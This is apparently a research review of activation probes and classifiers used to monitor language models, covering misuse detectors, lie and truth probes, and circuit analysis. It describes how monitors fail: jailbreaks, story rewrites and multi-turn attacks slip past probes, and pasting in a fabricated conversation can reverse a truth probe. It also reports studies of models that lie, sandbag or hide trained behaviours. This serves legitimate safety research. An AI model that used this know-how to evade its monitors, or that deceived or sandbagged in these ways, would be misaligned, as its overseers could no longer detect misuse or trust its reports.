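The multi-turn attacks start with innocent or ambiguous questions about security and become openly malicious over several turns. The mean probe missed 63 percent of these, the attention probe 36 percent and the rolling-window probe 26 percent. Dilution by the harmless early turns may explain some of the mean probe's misses. But those turns don't lower the rolling-window probe's maximum, so dilution can't explain why that probe missed three times as many of these attacks as short ones. Perhaps no ten-token passage scores high enough when the harm depends on the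 direction of the conversation.

The moving-average probe missed 5 percent of multi-turn attacks but flagged 75 percent of the harmless security conversations. Those conversations imitate the attacks without becoming malicious, so the probe was apparently reacting to the subject. The rolling-window probe flagged 11 percent of the harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the conversations, flagged 20 percent of the harmless ones and missed 14 percent of the attacks. The percentages for harmless conversations are consistent with a set of only 61, so 11 percent means seven false alarms, and the ranking of the better detectors is uncertain.

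The probes' training data included 41 examples of multi-turn attacks but no long inputs. That may be too few examples, or the synthetic conversations may vary too much. The team didn't test the effect of adding more.

### Disguised attacks

The team applied each of several publicly available jailbreaks, which disguise a request, to the short attacks in the test set. The rolling-window probe missed 2.4 percent of the disguised attacks, compared with 8.6 percent of the undisguised ones, perhaps because a well-known jailbreak looks suspicious in itself. The mean probe missed 70 percent of the disguised attacks, so the text a jailbreak adds can apparently make an attack harder for one probe to detect and easier for another.

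New disguises were much harder to detect. In the automated red teaming, a Gemini model rewrote each attack as part of a story. Rewriting could make a harmful request harmless, so a grading model checked Gemini's answer to each story. An attack counted only if that answer was at least as harmful as the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. The rolling-window probe missed 42 percent of these attacks. Detectors that read the text directly also missed many, with Gemini 2.5 Flash missing 21 percent and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missing 34 percent.

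One maximum-based probe missed only 4 percent of the stories, probably because it flagged far too much in general. It also flagged 44 percent of ordinary long prompts and 70 percent of harmless security conversations.

A determined attacker would probably do better than the red-teaming model, which got one attempt at each attack in the final test. In early trials the team let the model revise its attempts over ten rounds, telling it whether it had got past the monitor. This worked less well than repeating the first round. With improved instructions, a single attempt succeeded 26 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 95 percent of the time, although some requests are surely harder than others. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

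The threshold also makes a large difference. In an earlier version of the work, the team gave missed attacks a fifth of their later weight when setting the threshold. With the same rolling-window design, the probe then raised false alarms on 0.2 percent of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7 percent. But it missed 10 percent of long attacks instead of 3 percent, and 70 percent of the red-teaming stories instead of 42 percent.

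An operator can partly avoid this trade-off by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8 percent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination has a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. The team also reports that a combination can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is more certain than the accuracy gain.

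### Why a near-perfect AUROC is compatible with missed attacks

AUROC is a poor measure of how well a detector works at the false alarm rates a large service can tolerate. An AUROC of 0.999 means that, on average, 0.1 percent of harmless prompts score higher than a harmful one. If the detector's threshold is set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, every attack it misses has at least that 1 percent scoring above it, so it can miss at most 0.1/1, or a tenth, of the attacks. If it may flag only 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.1/0.1, or 100 percent. An AUROC of 0.999 therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any attacks at that rate.

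That is the worst case, but large gaps between AUROC and the share of harmful prompts caught at a low false positive rate do occur. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted harm detectors on 12 small models and got an average AUROC of 0.982. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detectors caught 80 percent of harmful prompts. A simpler fitting method lowered the AUROC by only 0.007 but lowered the share caught by 9 percentage points. A separate safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught 30 percent. All the prompts were single requests in clean English, so these figures don't cover multi-turn conversations or disguised requests.

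The same study tested whether a probe direction fitted on a base model also works in its chat version. In three of the four model families, the direction lost at most 0.010 of AUROC in the chat model. In Gemma 3 it lost 0.057, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1 percent false positive rate fell from 75 to 18 percent.

AUROC also depends on the test prompts, because a probe can get a near-perfect score by learning something that happens to separate two datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that told one set of harmful questions from ordinary instructions with over 98 percent accuracy on held-out examples. On two other collections of harmful requests, most of the probes caught fewer than a third, and some caught almost none. The researchers then trained probes on several harmful collections and replaced the dangerous content in those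 prompts while keeping the grammar, for instance by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes still flagged most of the sanitised prompts. Most of these false alarms went away when GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts, so the probes had largely learned how harmful prompts are phrased.

Training on more datasets reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, repeatedly left one out of training, and tested the probe on it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they didn't. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations 89 percent of the time. But a gap also appeared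 among datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

Both studies used the activation at a single token near the end of the prompt, which may not be the best choice. Kramár and colleagues' probes use every token, so the warning about test data applies to them, but these figures don't apply directly.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested whether probes offer anything that simpler methods don't. They used 15 chat models and 2,248 prompts reworded to make harmful requests sound respectable and harmless ones sound alarming. On familiar prompts, every activation-based detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded ones, a published method that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts fell to a median of 0.62. A linear probe trained on 4,000 examples reached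 0.81. A classifier trained on the same examples, but using only general-purpose text embeddings and nothing from inside the chat model, reached 0.79.

They also set each detector's threshold so that it flagged harmless prompts as often as the chat model refused them, typically about one in twenty. The models refused 32 percent of the harmful prompts and the linear probe flagged 31 percent, so on these prompts the probe was no better at finding harm than checking whether the model refused.

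Reading the activation at the last marker before the answer, where the model's planned response shows up, raised the share caught to 44 percent. But scores there follow the model's decision to refuse, so they are less useful as an independent check on that decision. Some of the gain also came from refusals that the researchers' word-matching rule had miscounted as answers. Linear probes at the end of the user's request had one clear advantage over the text classifier, in handling persuasive framing.

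Smith and colleagues' 0.999 may therefore be correct for their prompts. They trained on several jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that look harmful, which removes some easy shortcuts. Kramár and colleagues measured something different. They fixed the threshold on short prompts, and their tests included harmless security questions that closely resemble attacks and inputs thousands of times as long.

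### Training on synthetic conversations

Developers often have no labelled examples from the setting where a probe will run. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested whether invented examples can replace real ones. Their target is broader than misuse. They call an interaction high-stakes if the model's output could have serious consequences, as when a worried patient asks for medical advice.

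The researchers had GPT-4o write the training prompts, in varied tones, languages and lengths, and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily. They trained the probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical dialogues, tool-using conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers. An attention probe did best on the development data, with an average AUROC above 0.95. Probes that used only the last token consistently performed poorly.

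On the test sets, the probes ranked prompts about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and needed roughly a millionth of the computation. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, however, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55 percent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms affect users. They suggest using probes as a first filter, where a false alarm leads only to some extra computation.

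The test may have been easier than real use, because GPT-4o also labelled the outside datasets and the team discarded the cases it found ambiguous. Half the remaining cases were high-stakes, probably far more than in ordinary traffic, although the balance doesn't affect the AUROC or the share of high-stakes cases caught at a fixed false positive rate.

Adding 32 real examples from the outside datasets to the synthetic ones noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model. Synthetic data still helped when 256 real examples were available. These results are encouraging for developers who can label a few dozen real cases, but less so for rare attacks, where even 32 examples may be hard to find.

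### What Google and Anthropic report from live traffic

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. They give no error rates from that deployment. The ordinary prompts in their tests include real traffic with personal information removed, so the false alarm rates on short prompts are probably the closest substitute.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer of the chat model while the model writes its answer, so the probe works on rollouts as well as user input. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and whether it is blocked depends on a weighted average of the two scores.

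The probe has to judge an exchange before it ends, although the training labels describe complete exchanges. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score during those beginnings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens during training and weight the error at each position by

exp(averaged score at this position)/(sum of exp(averaged score) over all positions)

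Positions that the probe scores as harmless then get little weight. A single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a lot of weight, which is appropriate if one alarm blocks everything that follows. In live use, the probe switches to a moving average, which takes less memory.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack earlier systems, with a threshold that flagged 0.1 percent of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded. The rolling-window probe in the Google tests missed between 2.4 and 42 percent, depending on the kind of attack, but the two sets of results are hard to compare because the subject is different and the team's probe sees the answer as well as the request. The team also cut all the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the test did not measure how the probe performs on prompts of 900,000 tokens.

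From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the full system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe sent 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent overall. According to Anthropic's public summary, the system adds about 1 percent more computation, compared with 23.7 percent for the first version.

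Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent for the first system. The 0.38 percent comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which measured the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 additional refusals. In their side-by-side comparison, the rebuilt older system flagged 0.073 percent of live traffic, and a two-stage system without a probe flagged 0.036 percent. The probe seems mainly to reduce compute, and it does not clearly reduce false alarms.

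A flag rate limits how many false alarms there can be. If a system flags 500 of a million exchanges, at most 500 of those flags are wrong. This limit is useful when measured on real traffic, because no laboratory dataset reproduces the variety of that traffic, and because false alarms add up when a monitor checks the same user or agent many times.

The flag rate gives almost no information about missed attacks. Suppose the million exchanges include 100 attacks and the system catches them all, with 400 false alarms. It flags 500 exchanges and misses no attacks. If there were instead 10,000 attacks and the system caught only 100, with the same 400 false alarms, it would still flag 500 exchanges but miss 99 percent of the attacks. Reviewing the flagged exchanges would turn up 100 attacks in either case.

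The second classifier can't catch attacks that the probe misses, because it receives only the 5.5 percent of exchanges that the probe sends on. The system treats the other 94.5 percent as harmless. Someone would have to examine a random sample of those exchanges to estimate how many attacks the probe misses. If one exchange in 100,000 were an attack and the probe missed half of them, a reviewer would find about one missed attack per 200,000 exchanges.

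The usual substitute is to pay people to attack the system. Paid attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's system and found one serious weakness, defined as a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight. These figures don't give a miss rate, because the attempts include early experiments and requests that the chat model would have refused anyway. A similar programme had also found no universal method against the earlier two-stage system, but experts outside that programme found some using automated tools and a lot of effort.

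Flag rates are also hard to compare over time, because the developer chooses the threshold. Anthropic says it sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", accepting that they will block some harmless requests, and that it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model. A higher flag rate for that model could result from the larger margin, a change in what users ask for, or a worse detector.

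A probe that scores each exchange separately could miss an attack that is visible only across many exchanges, even if it scores each one correctly. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes intruders using stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them. Anthropic reportedly caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

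## Truth and deception probes, from single statements to conversations

Truth and deception probes are meant to detect whether a model's own statements are false or whether the model is lying, while misuse probes are meant to detect harm in user requests. Researchers usually fit truth and deception probes on lists of one-line facts and hope to use them on chat models in the middle of a conversation.

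### Lists of true and false sentences

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers that could separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), found that a single direction in the activations accounts for most of this separation. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), describe how to train such a probe. A researcher lists simple true and false sentences on one topic, such as the locations of cities or the meanings of Spanish words, and fits the probe on the activations at the last token of each. The researcher gives the model these sentences as plain text, without a user, question or chat template.

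Levinstein and Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers misjudged negated versions of their training sentences. A probe could fail this way if it had learned only that "Lima" and "Peru" belong together, because it would then score both "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is not in Peru" as true.

The problem depends partly on which layer the probe reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on affirmative sentences were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences from layer 4 onward. On negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning that they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones, while probes from the middle layers got them right. Testing only on affirmative sentences would not have revealed the failure in the earlier layers. *Probing the Geometry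 of Truth* (2025) suggests that the choice of language model also matters, perhaps more than the design of the probe, although it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

Several groups, including Orgad and colleagues (2025), also reported that probes fitted on one kind of truth did not carry over to another, and some concluded that models represent different kinds of truth separately. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, think this conclusion was premature. In the chat model Llama-3.3-70B, they fitted a probe on each of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics), and each probe worked well on the other four.

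But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects. A single probe fitted on all the datasets did well on each one, so a shared direction existed, but training on the narrower datasets had not found it.

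Ying and colleagues also compared base and chat models. Probes fitted on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. On their own kind of data, the chat-model probes all scored above 0.95. Chat training made transfer worse, but most of the loss was already present in the base model.

Even the chat template can make a truth probe fail. Von Klinski and colleagues fitted a probe on plain sentences and tested it on answers from Llama-3.3-70B, some of them false because the model was playing a character such as a flat-earther. The AUROC was 0.628, and rose to 0.899 when they put the same training sentences into the model's turn of a chat and read the marker at the end of that turn. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a plain-text probe for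 the same model does transfer to sentences in the chat template, with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, but is no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

### Training on an instruction to deceive

A false statement may be an honest mistake, so a truth probe is only an indirect lie detector. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), tried to detect the intention to deceive, using training data hardly more complicated than a list of facts. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the method is to write a simple fact into the model's answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the fact.

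The last five tokens of each fact are left out. A fragment such as "The blue whale is the" doesn't show whether the sentence will end truthfully, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on much richer situations. In some, the model played a character with a reason to lie. In others, it concealed insider trading or *sandbagged*, meaning it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. The team reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat answers.

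*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that that detection rate was too high because the released code set the wrong threshold. The probe's score for an answer is the average over its tokens, so the threshold should be the level that 1 percent of harmless *answers* exceed. The code instead used the level that 1 percent of *tokens*, pooled from all the harmless answers, exceed. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the detection rate on role play fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

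The two thresholds can differ because long answers contribute more tokens. Suppose 98 harmless answers have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 4. Only 10 of the 19,610 tokens score above 0, so a threshold just above 0 flags 0.05 percent of tokens but 2 of the 100 answers, twice the intended rate of 1 percent.

Catching 73 percent of lies after training on one-line facts is impressive, but results are much worse on other datasets. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets, where the average AUROC was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 when instructions told the model to convince the user of something false, but 0.374 on a dataset where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned. Probes fitted on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so on those nine,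 the activations contained enough information to separate the model's lies from its honest answers.

They also trained 2,000 variants of the probe to see which choices matter. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in performance, the choice of layer for 2.7 percent and the choice of facts for 2.5 percent. The best single wording raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Picking the best wording for each dataset afterward raised it to 0.797, but an operator could do that only by knowing in advance how the model would lie.

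### Which lies the probes miss

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests this systematically with 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models generated. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing encourages it to lie. One of the benchmark's seven settings involves insider trading. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes two others. In one, a system prompt orders the model to be honest or deceptive about a simple statement. In the other, fine-tuned models answer reading questions wrongly whenever the prompt opens with a trigger phrase.

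On most of the settings, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions did little better than chance at a threshold that flags 1 percent of ordinary answers, as Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, recount. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give AUROCs for the other four settings, using the chat model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They compared an ordinary probe at two depths with one fitted on the test setting itself, which read the model's activations on a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive:

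| What the model lies about | Ordinary probe, 20% depth | Ordinary probe, 66% depth | Probe fitted on the setting, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, after fine-tuning to keep this secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

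The ordinary probe is far below chance in the last row, so it must be picking up something that makes it tend to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of Llama-3.3-70B's 139 lies in this setting were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial, without reading any activations, has an AUROC of 0.916. Any probe that responds to the wording of a denial will therefore look either very good or very bad here, depending on whether that wording raises or lowers its deception score.

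A probe on honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Even the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies at the threshold set on ordinary answers, because every score in this setting fell below it. This is an extreme case of the threshold shift that also affects misuse probes.

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The layer-40 probe's AUROC fell to 0.779. A new direction, which they built by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, reached 0.793. The best 2.5 percent of random directions scored above 0.733, so there is some signal, but not much. Some of it may come from differences between the questions.

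Some of the labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the multiple-choice setting for Llama-3.3-70B, and the checker disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34 percent of the samples labeled as lies. If the checker is mostly right, many of these "lies" are true and a detector should not flag them. That would help explain why even a probe fitted on this setting reached only 0.82.

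A fine-tuned model might also no longer encode the fact it denies. To rule this out as far as possible, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 reasoning models with hidden behaviours and kept only the answers in which the written reasoning showed awareness of the behaviour. They then fitted a new set of detectors on each model. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on these models.

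The drop could come from fine-tuning or from the kind of lie, so Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model a system prompt that made it hide the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe again had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so the kind of lie was enough to make it fail. A probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?" reached 0.85 with the system prompt, but its median on the fine-tuned models was 0.65. For that probe, fine-tuning is the more likely cause of the drop.

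A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the fine-tuned models, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the lie. The probes may still be useful as one piece of evidence among many. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), deception probes gave clearly raised scores on one sandbagging model, but on another their scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when a password had unlocked its full ability.

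### How factuality directions change over a conversation

All of these tests measure whether a probe works on a new dataset. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe keeps working on the same questions as a conversation goes on. They mainly used the 27-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 3.

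They wrote two kinds of yes/no question with a language model's help, balanced so that "yes" was correct half the time. Generic questions cover basic science and the model's identity, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The others concern the topic of a particular conversation. For each question, the team entered "Yes" as the model's answer, and then "No", and saved the activation on that word both times. They fitted logistic regression on the generic questions to predict which answers were factual. To summarise how well the probe works at any point in a conversation, they used a margin:

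margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the non-factual one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative total means the probe has reversed and now places the non-factual answers on the factual side.

A probe fitted without any preceding conversation reversed when the team told the model that it was "opposite day" and added just two questions with wrong answers. It then scored false answers to other science questions as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

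Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. So they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled by their true answers. The new probe had to work whether or not the instructions called for the truth. They used it for their main experiments.

The probe still reversed over two longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the team entered the scripts as if it had produced the model's side. By the end of each, the margin for questions about the topic was negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The probe reads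 only the activation on the answer, so the dilution that defeats some misuse probes can't explain the reversal.

The answers Gemma itself preferred changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness script | Correct after the chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
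| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

When the team repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation with Gemma and let it write its own replies, the reversal was similar to the one from the scripted conversation. Replayed scripts are therefore a reasonable substitute for real conversations in experiments, at least for this effect. Someone could also reverse a probe by pasting in a conversation that never took place.

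The change depends on the role the model is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. It hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the user had asked for as a story. A story about a language model becoming conscious moved it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

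The team partly undid the reversal by adding a final exchange to the chakras script, in which the user says the model is under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved much of the way back but didn't become positive. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly got worse, even though Gemma still answered about 95 percent of them correctly.

The reversal appears at nearly every layer where the probe can detect factuality at all. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of the earlier conversation. Qwen3 14B, from another developer, reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered the harder questions too poorly for the team to test the rest. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels, did no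 better, and after a long conversation it often fell below chance even on generic facts.

A conversation can also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction on the token just before the answer, where steering can still influence what the model says. With no prior conversation, adding the direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras script, adding the same direction made "no" more likely. On questions about consciousness, it had about the same effect before and after the script. Testing the intervention in one long conversation therefore may not show how it will work in another.

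The team tested only a few conversations and chose dramatic ones to get a clear effect. The results don't show that the probe would reverse over a long but ordinary session, such as fixing software. Asking the test question might itself change the role the model is playing.

### Has the probe lost the concept, or has the model taken a role?

One explanation for the reversal is that the probe measured a correlate of truth rather than truth itself, and that the correlation held in short exchanges but not in the conversation. The activations could then still represent truth along a direction that nobody fitted. The other explanation is that the model represents what is true for whichever character it is playing, and the probe measures this correctly. Lampinen and colleagues lean toward the role-play account and doubt that the model's underlying knowledge has changed.

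Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how the first explanation can work. In a simple game, a prompt tells the model a secret that is either 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on those exchanges could be measuring either one. With rivals, they are always opposites, so for any such probe

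AUROC for the truth = 1 − AUROC for the required answer

One version of Gemma, trained with rewards to play the game, lied to every rival in the test. A probe fitted on its exchanges with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on exchanges with rivals. By the equation, its AUROC for the required answer was 0.994. A probe fitted on exchanges with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

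This comparison slightly favors the second probe, which had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the secret, so the probe may be detecting information copied from the prompt rather than anything the model has worked out. Still, the comparison shows that a reversal in a truth probe's predictions is weak evidence that the model no longer represents the truth.

Von Klinski and colleagues found the same confusion between honesty and instruction-following in most published probes. In one test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model might answer "(13)" or "[11]". The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.170 on this test, so it usually scored the wrong but obedient answers as more honest. In another test, they put both the true and the false answer after the same system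 prompt, such as one telling the model to be a flat-earther. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

They then trained a probe on simple facts, negated facts, and questions where the system prompt calls for the wrong answer. Under the flat-earther kind of prompt, the probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.976 in Llama and at least 0.900 in two Gemma models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that Lampinen and colleagues used.

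That is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the role-play explanation, in which the model has no representation of the truth outside its role. But it doesn't settle what happened in the conversations, where Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed even though they had also trained it on exchanges that called for wrong answers. The prompts could explain the difference, since one sentence telling a model to be a flat-earther may change less than many turns of speaking as a god. The questions could also explain it, because whether a model is conscious is much less clear than whether the Earth is round, though this is a weaker objection to the chakras result. The probes also read different tokens.

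Sturgeon and colleagues provide some evidence that roles differ in how much they change what a model represents as true. They had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures and used truth probes to score claims that are false today but that the figure would have believed. On a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 that of true ones, fine-tuning the model to speak as the character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by them 14 percent of the time. A more thorough form of character training raised the scores by 0.12 and the share defended to 62 percent. Training on bad advice, which causes emergent misalignment, raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. System prompts and a few examples also changed the model's statements with little effect on its truth representation. The researchers didn't test long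 conversations, whose effect could fall anywhere in this range.

Both explanations may be partly right. A model could have one direction for what its current character would say and another for what is true. Ying and colleagues did find that broad and narrow truth directions coexist, but adding the broadest one slightly lowered the model's confidence in correct answers. So even if a probe recovers the truth during role play, the model may not use that direction to produce its answer.

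The obvious experiment is to fit a probe on labelled answers from several role-play conversations and test it on a conversation about something else. If the probe works there, better training data would fix the problem. If it fails despite plenty of varied training examples, the role-play explanation becomes much more plausible, and an operator might do better to repeat the question in a fresh conversation. Repeating the question would help with general claims, such as those about chakras, but not with claims about what the model did ten turns earlier.

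## Circuits found on templated prompts and tested on other inputs

A circuit is a claim about how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. When the prompts change, that claim can fail in more ways than a claim from a probe or dictionary about what the model represents. The same components may be involved but behave differently, or they may behave as before while other components now do most of the computation.

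The claim that a circuit "generalises" can therefore mean several things. It can mean that the same components matter, so switching them off still changes the answer. It can mean that they do the same job, such as copying a name. Or it can mean that the circuit is sufficient, so the model still answers correctly with everything else switched off. A study can show any one of these without showing the others.

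### How patching finds a circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), the skill described earlier of completing "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit behind this skill in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They focused on its 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens.

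Their main tool is a form of *activation patching*, which needs prompts in matched pairs. The partner of the sentence above might be "When Carl and Dora went to the shop, Emma gave a drink to", which has the same grammar but no repeated name. Researchers run the model on both sentences and save the activations. Then they run the first sentence again, replacing one head's output with its output on the second sentence, and measure how much the answer changes. The usual measure is the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its score for "Ben". If the difference falls from 3.5 to 1.5 after the replacement, the head was carrying needed information about the names.

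Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, starting with the "name mover" heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence. The full circuit has 26 heads, and they summarise it as a three-step algorithm: find all the names, discard any that are repeated, and output what remains.

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, the researchers kept it running and replaced the outputs of the other heads with their averages over the control sentences. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87 percent. But the circuit is not a complete account, since switching off all the name movers in the full model reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over the copying. The researchers also searched for the worst case and found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

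### What the template decides in advance

All the sentences in this study come from 15 templates, and the averages come from sentences with the same template and random names. The averages therefore preserve whatever stays constant within a template, including the fact that somebody is giving something to somebody and that a name should come next. The circuit doesn't have to compute this information. It explains how GPT-2 chooses between two names, but not how the model works out that a name is needed, and the 87 percent figure doesn't cover that earlier step. In a conversation, working out what kind of answer the user wants is often most of the problem.

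Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, make this point with tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose true circuits are therefore known. In one, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under the first method. They conclude that the method of switching components off partly defines the task.

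The same choices affect the score of the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues got a median faithfulness well over 100 percent when they switched off connections between heads instead of whole heads. The score was higher when the sentence began "When Ben and Anna" than when it began "When Anna and Ben", and it rose with the number of control sentences in the average. Scores also varied widely between individual prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

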